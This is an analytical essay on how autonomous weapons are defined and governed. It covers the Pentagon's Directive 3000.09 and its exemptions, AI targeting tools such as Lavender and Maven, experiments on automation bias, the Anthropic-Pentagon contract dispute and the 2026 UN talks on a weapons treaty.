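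The other way to beat jamming is to have the drone choose the target as well. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. Tan writes that it can operate where radio control is impossible and reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it is an autonomous weapon under the directive. The description is uncertain because it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Tan qualifies it with "reportedly".

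Bondar and Mande say that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone, and that Russia has come closest with the "fully autonomous" V2U. Later they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which seems to conflict with the first statement. The two could both be true if "end-to-end" is a stricter standard than "fully autonomous", and their description of it does include planning a route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike. The directive requires none of these capabilities for a drone to count as autonomous.

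### Whether approving a target means selecting it

Software that proposes targets may run far from any weapon. It sifts intelligence, lists people or buildings to attack and passes the list to an officer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have neglected such software, which the directive does not cover, because they wrongly presume that people remain in control. The officer's approval counts as target selection under the directive, and the dispute is over whether it should.

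Air combat provides a good argument that a person who relies on a computer to identify a target still selects it. Scharre and Horowitz describe combat beyond visual range, where a computer identifies a possible enemy aircraft and the fighter pilot has no picture of it. The pilot weighs the computer's data with the aircraft's speed, altitude and identification signals, and decides whether to shoot. Few people would deny that the pilot has selected the target. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the Israeli military takes the same position on its AI tools, holding that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

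A person without the time or information to disagree with a machine is hardly deciding anything. Gubrud wrote that human control is not meaningful if operators "just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability". The usual example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

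Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, side partly with Israel. They think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. That would clear the individual officers of carelessness. But if commanders decide that any man who scores above a certain level is a legitimate target, they have chosen a rule and the software picks out the people who fit it, so it matters a great deal what the officer checks afterwards.

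The American system at the centre of the debate is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help people find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

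The strike on the girls' school in Minab happened in that war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, put the toll at about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

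These explanations point to different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer with the same file might also have approved the strike, and the remedy is better data. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the fault lies in the chain of command. Only the third explanation, reliance on AI, involves someone approving the strike without exercising judgment. None of the accounts suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself, so moving the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike.

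### What experiments show about people who approve

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. If officers have a strong automation bias, their approval is a weak safeguard. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, about 1,000 in each. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether it was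 right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge is the most dangerous amount. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they are not error rates.

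The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues did measure errors. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the comparison group followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. The cadets made that mistake less than half as often, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, a broadly sensible response.

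Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education explains the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets resisted bad advice mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public group identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and in the original experiment those who did well in practice changed their answers less. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets are "probably not representative of the average military right now".

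Evidence from people closer to the real task points towards algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what is apparently the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but giving them more detail closed the gap. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns against reading too much into one study.

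Aversion to automation can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

None of the experiments reproduces the conditions that critics of Lavender describe. In the aircraft test, the advice was wrong so often that a wary participant had reason to distrust it. A fielded system would presumably be right far more often, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate. An officer who has seen 200 good proposals in a row may stop checking the next one. Volume also matters. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One officer working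 an eight-hour shift could spend nearly ten minutes on each of those 50, but at 20 seconds each would finish in about 17 minutes.

Shereshevsky considers this growth in volume a greater danger than automation bias. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Software removes some of that limit, so destruction could increase without any officer making a mistake. Horowitz worries more about misplaced trust, which puts him closer to the critics than his cadet results might suggest. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he sees the main risk as generals who over-trust their dashboards rather than killer drones. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also places the danger in how people use machines.

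The evidence does not show that human approval is always a rubber stamp, or that it is a reliable check under pressure. A military could test its own officers by inserting a few known errors into the target proposals and counting how many the officers approve. The results would be better evidence of whether people are selecting targets than any definition could be.

### "Fully autonomous" in the Anthropic dispute

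The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" became politically important in early 2026, although the Pentagon's directive does not define it. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed restrictions on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented against a prominent American technology company.

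Anthropic was not refusing to take part in targeting. Maven reportedly ran on its model, Claude, during the war with Iran. In June, The Next Web reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. That suggests Anthropic draws its line at the final human decision, much as the directive does, which would allow a model to propose a target to an officer.

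The Pentagon did not need to define full autonomy, because its test was whether a use was lawful, and no US law is known to ban autonomous weapons as such. The official who told NOTUS that a human had "always been in the loop" went further, implying that the weapons Anthropic feared did not exist. The two sides could agree about every weapon now in service and still disagree about the contract, because Anthropic wanted a promise about future use and the department refused to let a supplier set such terms.

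The phrase "fully autonomous" would have caused trouble even if both sides had wanted to agree on a restriction. Scharre and Horowitz use it for machines that people cannot intervene in, which excludes a ship's defensive gun that a sailor can stop. Tan applies it to any weapon that is able and authorised to select and attack targets without human intervention, which could include the gun. A supplier that refuses to work on fully autonomous weapons could therefore help a ship shoot down missiles under Scharre and Horowitz's definition but not under Tan's. A contract could avoid this ambiguity by listing the functions that the model must not perform, such as authorising an attack on a target that no person has chosen.

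In an account from the summer of 2026, Liang reports no settlement. The update to the directive will not resolve the dispute by itself, because a company's contract can be more restrictive than the department's policy.

### Proposals to repair the vocabulary

Tan wants the department to define specific target groups more precisely and show how its definitions apply to weapons it already has, partly to clarify who is responsible for violations. If a swarm breaks the law of war while hunting down scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target is responsible.

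Tan also wants the department to plan for what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. For example, one agent might assign drones to an area, a second might rank what they find, and a third might send the order to fire. No single drone or program would select and attack a target on its own. Tan thinks this could strain a policy built around individual weapons, but he does not propose wording to deal with it.

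In CSIS's analysis, Bondar and Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether inside a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The three agents would then count together or separately, depending on how officials read "agent". They argue that the lethal decision has moved from the drone to the software that directs it, so a rule that covers only the drone will miss that decision.

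The change may be smaller than it looks, because in 2015 Scharre and Horowitz already counted the munition, launching platform, sensors, communications links and targeting process as parts of a "weapon system". On that reading, software that selects targets and orders the shots is already part of an autonomous weapon system. Saying so in the directive would still help, because officials under pressure to field systems quickly are unlikely to choose the broader reading on their own.

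Bondar and Mande's definition would not cover Lavender or Maven as their users describe them, because a person still approves each strike. Yet they also say that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a far wider standard that could include software that only recommends a target. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions. The narrow one would not address the problem of hasty approval, while the wide one would apply weapons rules to a great deal of ordinary intelligence software.

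## How other countries and the UN talks draw the line

Diplomats in Geneva have spent years trying to work out how to word a definition of an autonomous weapon, a problem that Tan, Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to solve. In September 2026 the diplomats agreed on a definition that is broader than the Pentagon's in an important respect, but in November they could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

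### Who takes part in the Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause unnecessary suffering or to hit soldiers and civilians alike. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts its membership at 128 countries. Members make rules through protocols, separate agreements that each deal with one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. They have adopted five so far, the latest in 2003.

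In 2016 the members set up a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Every member can take part. Other governments, the Red Cross, academics and campaign groups also attend and speak, but only the members decide. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This rule has helped to keep the United States, Russia, China and Israel in the talks.

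The group's 2023 instructions, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant the experts could draft rules but could not decide whether the rules would bind anyone. They met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

### The definition of September 2026

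The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the report's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers weapons and technical components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and "without intervention by a human being".

The most important word in the definition is "capable." Before the group adopted the report, its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the members' understanding of the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a system's abilities are what matter. The group had considered wording about a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted it.

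Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, a drone that can attack by itself is probably semi-autonomous if its owners always have an operator press a button first, but the UN definition covers it. The UN approach addresses Gubrud's worry about weapons that need a person only to say "Go". It also covers weapons whose users keep firm control, and the chair did not explain whether an ability disabled by a software lock counts. His statement is not part of the agreed text, and although no delegation challenged it when he invited comments, a government still could.

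Sari is more concerned about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), instead required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". That wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts it because, in a network of sensors, one device might find a target today and another tomorrow, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance.

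The looser wording has an advantage, however, because several software agents that share the work of choosing and attacking a target could count together as one autonomous weapon. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not have covered software that only advises people. The final wording probably does not cover it either, because an officer still approves each strike.

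Fitting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The report calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. Members accepted even this for conflicting reasons. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Austria wanted such a treaty. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a September meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

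### The General Assembly vote and the November conference

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted for the first resolution on the subject in 2023. The committee's texts go to the full Assembly, usually in December, but the Assembly cannot compel the CCW to act.

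A similarly large majority, 156 states, had supported a milder resolution in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. More significantly, governments were now proposing timetables for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the coming conference, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

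The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 November to decide between such proposals. Most members at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night, 20–21 November. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about 2 a.m., members would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

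Press accounts differ on how to describe the outcome. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presents it as a diluted agreement, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) presents it as a failure. Both are right, since the talks continue until 2028 and nobody has promised that they will produce law. The accounts also blame different countries. Stanciuc names Russia, JURIST adds the United States, and CNA adds Israel. Løvold records only Russian objections in the final hours but reports that the United States weakened the text earlier in the week.

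The change of verb may make little difference, because governments that want a protocol can "elaborate" one, and opponents could have blocked a negotiation too. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is a clearer defeat for supporters of a protocol. Russia refused that phrase even though the full title of the convention, which it had joined, begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

### One drone under six sets of rules

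Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack any tank of one model within an area ten kilometres by ten, and can call it back while the radio link holds. The drone is autonomous under the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

The UN definition covers this drone too. In den Bosch said that a weapon falls outside the definition only if people have determined the "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they had identified. The definition covers a weapon that chooses targets within a class. The American glossary uses almost the same example, so the US and UN definitions agree on what counts as a group.

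The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts the drone as autonomous. By its definition, quoted by Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, autonomous weapons "select and engage" targets "without human intervention". What the ICRC would allow depends on the target. In ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the organisation proposed two additions to the UN text:

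- a ban on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person sets off, or whose target profile represents people
- a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars

Both rules would allow the tank-hunting drone, because a tank is military by nature and the target profile describes a vehicle, even though the crew will probably die. The second rule forbids sending the drone after pickup trucks that fighters have been using, because a pickup is a military target only while someone is using it for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians by the time of the strike. The first rule forbids sending the drone after people with rifles. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that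 police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

Earlier drafts of the UN text included the rule on military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft left it out and contained no ban on targeting people. After the November conference, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for that ban.

France would call the drone partially autonomous. In its papers for the Geneva talks, it uses "fully autonomous" only for weapons that act without any human supervision or chain of command, by setting their own objectives or changing their mission without a person's approval. France rejects these weapons. It wants to regulate, but not ban, weapons that identify and attack targets within a framework that commanders have set, as this officer did by choosing the square and the model of tank. France could therefore keep a promise never to build fully autonomous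 weapons and still build a drone that Tan would call fully autonomous.

China's test is narrower still. In 2018 it listed five traits, and in 2022 it used them to describe weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon:

- carries enough of a payload to kill
- works without human intervention or control throughout its mission
- cannot be stopped once it has started
- kills regardless of conditions and targets
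- learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, the drone is acceptable because it lacks three of them. The officer can recall it, it attacks only one model of tank, and it does not teach itself anything on the way. Jamming might prevent the officer from recalling it, but it would still lack the other two traits. Armies seem unlikely to want a weapon with all five, so China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up much.

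Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. Since 2022, its policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Choosing the square and the model might be enough involvement over an empty desert but not near a town. The policy is close to the American standard of appropriate human judgment, but it lacks the definitions that American officials use to determine which weapons need senior review. An earlier definition, published in British doctrine in 2017, required an autonomous machine to understand "higher-level intent". The drone would have fallen well short of that because it only matches shapes to a profile.

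None of these six approaches would ban the tank-hunting drone outright, but they differ in what they require before anyone uses it. At the talks in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, France wanted to keep the UN definition broad, and several delegations stressed that covering a weapon did not mean prohibiting it. This approach is sensible because governments will try to narrow a definition that also serves as a ban until it excludes their own weapons, as the French and Chinese categories of forbidden weapons suggest.

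### The case for a ban and the replies to it

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York, published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012, two days before Carter signed the first version of the Pentagon's directive. *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and the following year Human Rights Watch helped launch Stop Killer Robots.

Machines cannot make the judgements that the law of war requires. An attacker has to decide whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone can turn these judgements into code.

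There may be nobody to hold responsible for what the machine does. If the drone destroys a school bus, the commander can deny ordering the attack, the programmer can say that nobody foresaw the error, and a court cannot punish the drone. In den Bosch described the same concern in March 2026, ThePrint reported, saying that the law of war places duties on states and people, not on machines, and that some governments want new rules to fill the gap.

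The third objection is that killing people by matching them to a profile treats them as objects, and that no one should be killed unless another person has decided it. This objection would hold even if the machines worked perfectly.

Stop Killer Robots wants a wide definition of autonomous weapons, with prohibitions on some of the weapons it covers and duties that apply to the rest, above all a duty to keep "meaningful human control". The campaign does not ask for a ban on everything that fits the definition, which would outlaw ship-defence guns that have been in service since 1980. It would also drop the word "lethal", because a weapon can blind people or destroy a hospital's generator without killing anyone directly. The weak point of the proposal is the word "meaningful", because whether the officer with the tank-hunting drone has meaningful control is as open to argument as whether the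 Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" are present.

Russia replies that existing law already covers these weapons in full. In the September transcript published by the United Nations, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive bans, expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war does, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States made a similar argument about harm in a 2018 paper for the talks, because better sensors and guidance can make strikes more accurate. Both governments prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

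The claim about accuracy is plausible for some weapons. A missile that recognises a warship may avoid hitting the ferry beside it. But this is an argument for better guidance, and a semi-autonomous missile can have that too. Accuracy is a reason to let the machine choose the target only where a person would choose worse or too slowly, as with a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles.

Sari identifies a problem with the claim that existing law is sufficient. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. When a pilot attacks a particular tank, someone can check that tank first. But an officer who launches a drone to hunt for tanks does not know which object it will attack, and can check only that tanks of that model belong to the enemy and that few civilians are nearby. The ICRC holds that people must complete the verification before launch. Sari argues that the duty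 applies to the actual object under attack, so some of the verification has to happen while the drone is flying, which requires either a person to stay in contact with the drone or the drone to do some of the verifying itself.

The law applies, as Russia says, but what it requires of the officer is not settled. A protocol could answer that question without banning any weapon. One diluted November draft took roughly this approach, proposing to "specify" and "codify" existing law.

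A more practical objection is that nobody could check whether states were obeying a ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval before attacking. A treaty could still give soldiers, courts and allies a rule to cite after an attack.

Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue one outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in the CCW had produced too little. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States unless it joined, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. For the foreseeable future, any binding limit on American autonomous weapons will have to come from ordinary legislation in Congress.

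### Inquiries and resolutions

Other legislatures have mostly tried to influence policy rather than control individual weapons. A special committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee was surprised to find that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and recommended that it adopt one. The committee's own definition of a fully autonomous weapon was one that, once activated, could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. The tank-hunting drone would be fully autonomous under this definition but is only partially autonomous under France's.

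The committee also asked the government to give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise its policy. In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition and said that existing law already prohibited the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. The inquiry could go no further, because a Lords committee can demand a reply but cannot dictate its content. Without a definition, a later committee that asks how many autonomous weapons Britain is buying may not get a number.

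In July 2018 the Belgian parliament adopted a resolution asking the government to support an international ban on autonomous weapons and to keep them out of the Belgian forces. Two months later, the European Parliament voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Neither text bound any government. Belgium was among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026, but it might well have done so without the resolution.

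The European Parliament had more effect when it decided how to spend money. The 2021 law that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, excludes lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over strikes against humans. A company that wants the money has to design a weapon that allows such control or one that does not target people. It is uncertain whether a strike on a crewed tank is a strike "against humans", and any EU country can still pay for an excluded weapon from its own budget.

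### Germany's threshold of 25 million euros

Germany's defence ministry must get approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the country's parliament, before it signs any contract worth more than 25 million euros. No American committee has this power over individual weapons contracts. Officials send the committee a paper on each purchase, and members can approve, postpone or refuse it, or attach conditions. The committee has recently dealt with about a hundred such papers a year.

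In February 2026 the committee approved first orders of roughly 270 million euros each for loitering munitions from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark. The ministry had prepared contracts that could have grown to more than 4 billion euros in total, but the members reportedly capped them at about 1 billion per company, so any larger purchase would need a new decision by the committee. Part of the public argument was about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, which is unrelated to how the drones select targets.

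When Helsing presented its HX-2 drone in 2024, it said the drone could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data link, while a person stayed "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. Whether that person was "in" or "on" the loop would decide the drone's class under the American directive. If the Pentagon bought the HX-2 and classed it as semi-autonomous, the purchase would be exempt from senior review however many drones it ordered. In Germany, the purchase went to elected politicians because of its price, and nobody had to settle the drone's class first.

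A cost threshold therefore covers large purchases of weapons that fall just short of autonomous, which are likely to account for most of the buying. It also covers expensive targeting software, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out. For example, a 100-million-euro contract for a system like Maven would have to go to the German committee. A price is harder to dispute than a phrase like "specific target group", although officials can divide one purchase into several smaller ones to stay under the threshold.

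Inexpensive changes with large consequences can also fall below the same 25-million-euro threshold. If a drone costs 20,000 euros, an order for 1,000 fully autonomous drones would cost 20 million euros and would not need the committee's approval. A 2-million-euro software update that removed the operator's approval from every drone already in service would not need it either, although a threshold based on autonomy is meant to detect that change.

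The German committee also reviews a weapon later, when the ministry is ready to buy it, often after years of development, while the Pentagon's senior officials are supposed to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. But the German members include the opposition and do not answer to the minister whose purchase they are judging. Outright refusals are unusual because the governing parties hold the majority, but the cap on the drone contracts shows that members will change a deal they dislike.

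A legislature could use both tests. The Bundestag could require every paper on a contract above 25 million euros to state whether the weapon can choose its own targets. It could also require a separate paper, regardless of price, when an update gives an existing weapon that ability.

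## Which weapons need senior approval and which are exempt

Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whether a weapon needs senior approval depends on who selects the target, what the weapon is protecting and what sort of force it uses. Cost plays no part, unlike in Germany, where a weapons contract goes to politicians if it costs enough. If the directive applies to a new weapon and none of the four exemptions covers it, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

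### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense lists seven things to which the 2023 directive does not apply:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells
- munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons

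A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's rules on testing, human judgment and clear displays for operators. Those rules do not apply to a weapon excluded from the directive, though other policies may. Allen's 2022 article for CSIS gave cyber weapons as an example of an exemption, but the directive excludes them. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer overstates the review requirement by applying it to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", although a purely semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review.

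Some of the exclusions are unsurprising, since unguided shells don't select targets and unexploded ordnance isn't designed as such. The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters more, because a program that spreads through an enemy's power network and shuts down any substations it finds could harm more people than a drone that hunts tanks. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the original directive had also excluded cyber capabilities, that several other policies govern them, and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement (DefenseScoop, 2023). Those policies justify the exclusion only if at least one requires a senior official to approve software that selects its own targets.

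The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as a robot boat that carries only cameras, but it applies once a weapon is added, such as a machine gun mounted on the deck.

The directive also does not cover science and technology work, the laboratory phase before a formal programme, Horowitz told Breaking Defense. The first senior review must happen before "formal development", which begins at Milestone B in the largest programmes, when the department commits to engineering a product, and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. A laboratory can therefore build a tank-hunting drone and test it against old hulls on a range before any senior official has considered it. This is partly reasonable because reviewers need a design to examine, but by then the weapon has a budget, a contractor and people whose careers depend on it.

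The directive is stricter about fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use under any method of buying it, including prototyping programs. The Army would therefore be fielding a weapon if it sent a dozen prototypes to a war.

### Four exemptions and their weak points

The directive does not give reasons for its exemptions, so readers have to infer them from what each one covers.

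Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval if no one intends them to work autonomously in any mode. An operator has chosen the target, so the ordinary process for buying guided weapons is arguably enough. Without this exemption, senior reviewers would have to consider nearly every guided missile the department buys. The exemption's weaknesses come from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what people intend and doesn't account for how carefully the operator approves targets.

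An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is exempt from senior approval if it defends an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. It must engage only materiel (equipment) and be used for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers.

The main argument for this exemption is that defenders have very little time. Eight missiles flying at 900 kilometres an hour would reach a ship 25 kilometres away in 100 seconds. A sailor who had to approve each shot in turn would have about 12 seconds per missile, and a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres would have only six seconds to hit each one. The targets usually have nobody aboard, and any that aren't shot down quickly could hit the ship.

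Some of the exemption's limits are unclear because the directive does not define "local" or "time-critical". The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered the static defence of manned installations and the "onboard defense" of manned platforms. The 2023 version adds "networked" defence and sets no maximum distance, so the exemption could cover a launcher on one island that protects a base on another.

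The 2012 exemption excluded "selecting humans as targets", but since 2023 the exemption has required materiel targets. Neither wording clearly excludes equipment with people in it, such as a fighter aircraft, which is materiel but carries a pilot.

The 2023 version also exempts from senior approval operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment. An uncrewed boat has no sailors aboard to drive off an attacker, so an enemy may try to sink it or tow it away.

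This is probably the weakest of the four exemptions. The previous one accepts some risk of a mistake because people will die if the defence is too slow. Here the weapon is protecting a machine, and its target may have a crew. The wording is also looser, because it omits both "local defense" and the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, it would let a robot boat fire on a vessel that has been approaching for half an hour, even though there was ample time to ask a person. It also sets no limit on where the robot can be, and a drone sent deep into hostile waters will meet many things it could be said to be defending itself against.

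Autonomous weapons that apply **non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel** are also exempt from senior approval. The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, such as jamming a radar. Unlike the two defensive exemptions, this one does not require a human supervisor. Jamming usually stops doing harm when the jammer is switched off, and the jammer often has to follow signals that change too fast for a person to track. But jamming may still kill people. A jammed drone can fall on a crowd, and a jammer that disrupts satellite navigation may also affect airliners.

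### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The service or agency developing a weapon submits it for review if review is required, so in practice that organisation also makes the first judgment about whether an exemption applies. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the department's acquisition guidance requires someone to document that judgment. According to the directive, the documentation "should occur" before formal development and again before fielding, whatever purchasing route the weapon takes.

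The directive does not specify who must sign this record or what evidence it should contain, and it does not require anyone to send a copy to the three reviewers. If a programme manager wrongly records a drone as semi-autonomous, the reviewers may never hear of it, and the error will remain in the acquisition files.

The working group that advises on such questions has members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. It gives advice when a service or agency asks. In 2023 Horowitz described it as "essentially a clearing house" for people with questions about systems they were developing. This helps engineers who are unsure, but it doesn't catch the mistakes of those who are confident and so never ask. The easiest remedy would be to send the working group every exemption record for autonomous weapons and a random sample of those for semi-autonomous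 weapons, which will be far more numerous.

### What the reviewers have to verify

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. Every official in a review must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. However, they all work for the secretary of defense, and some have other goals. The current under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is also the department's chief technology officer.

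The directive gives the reviewers a list of points to verify at each stage.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
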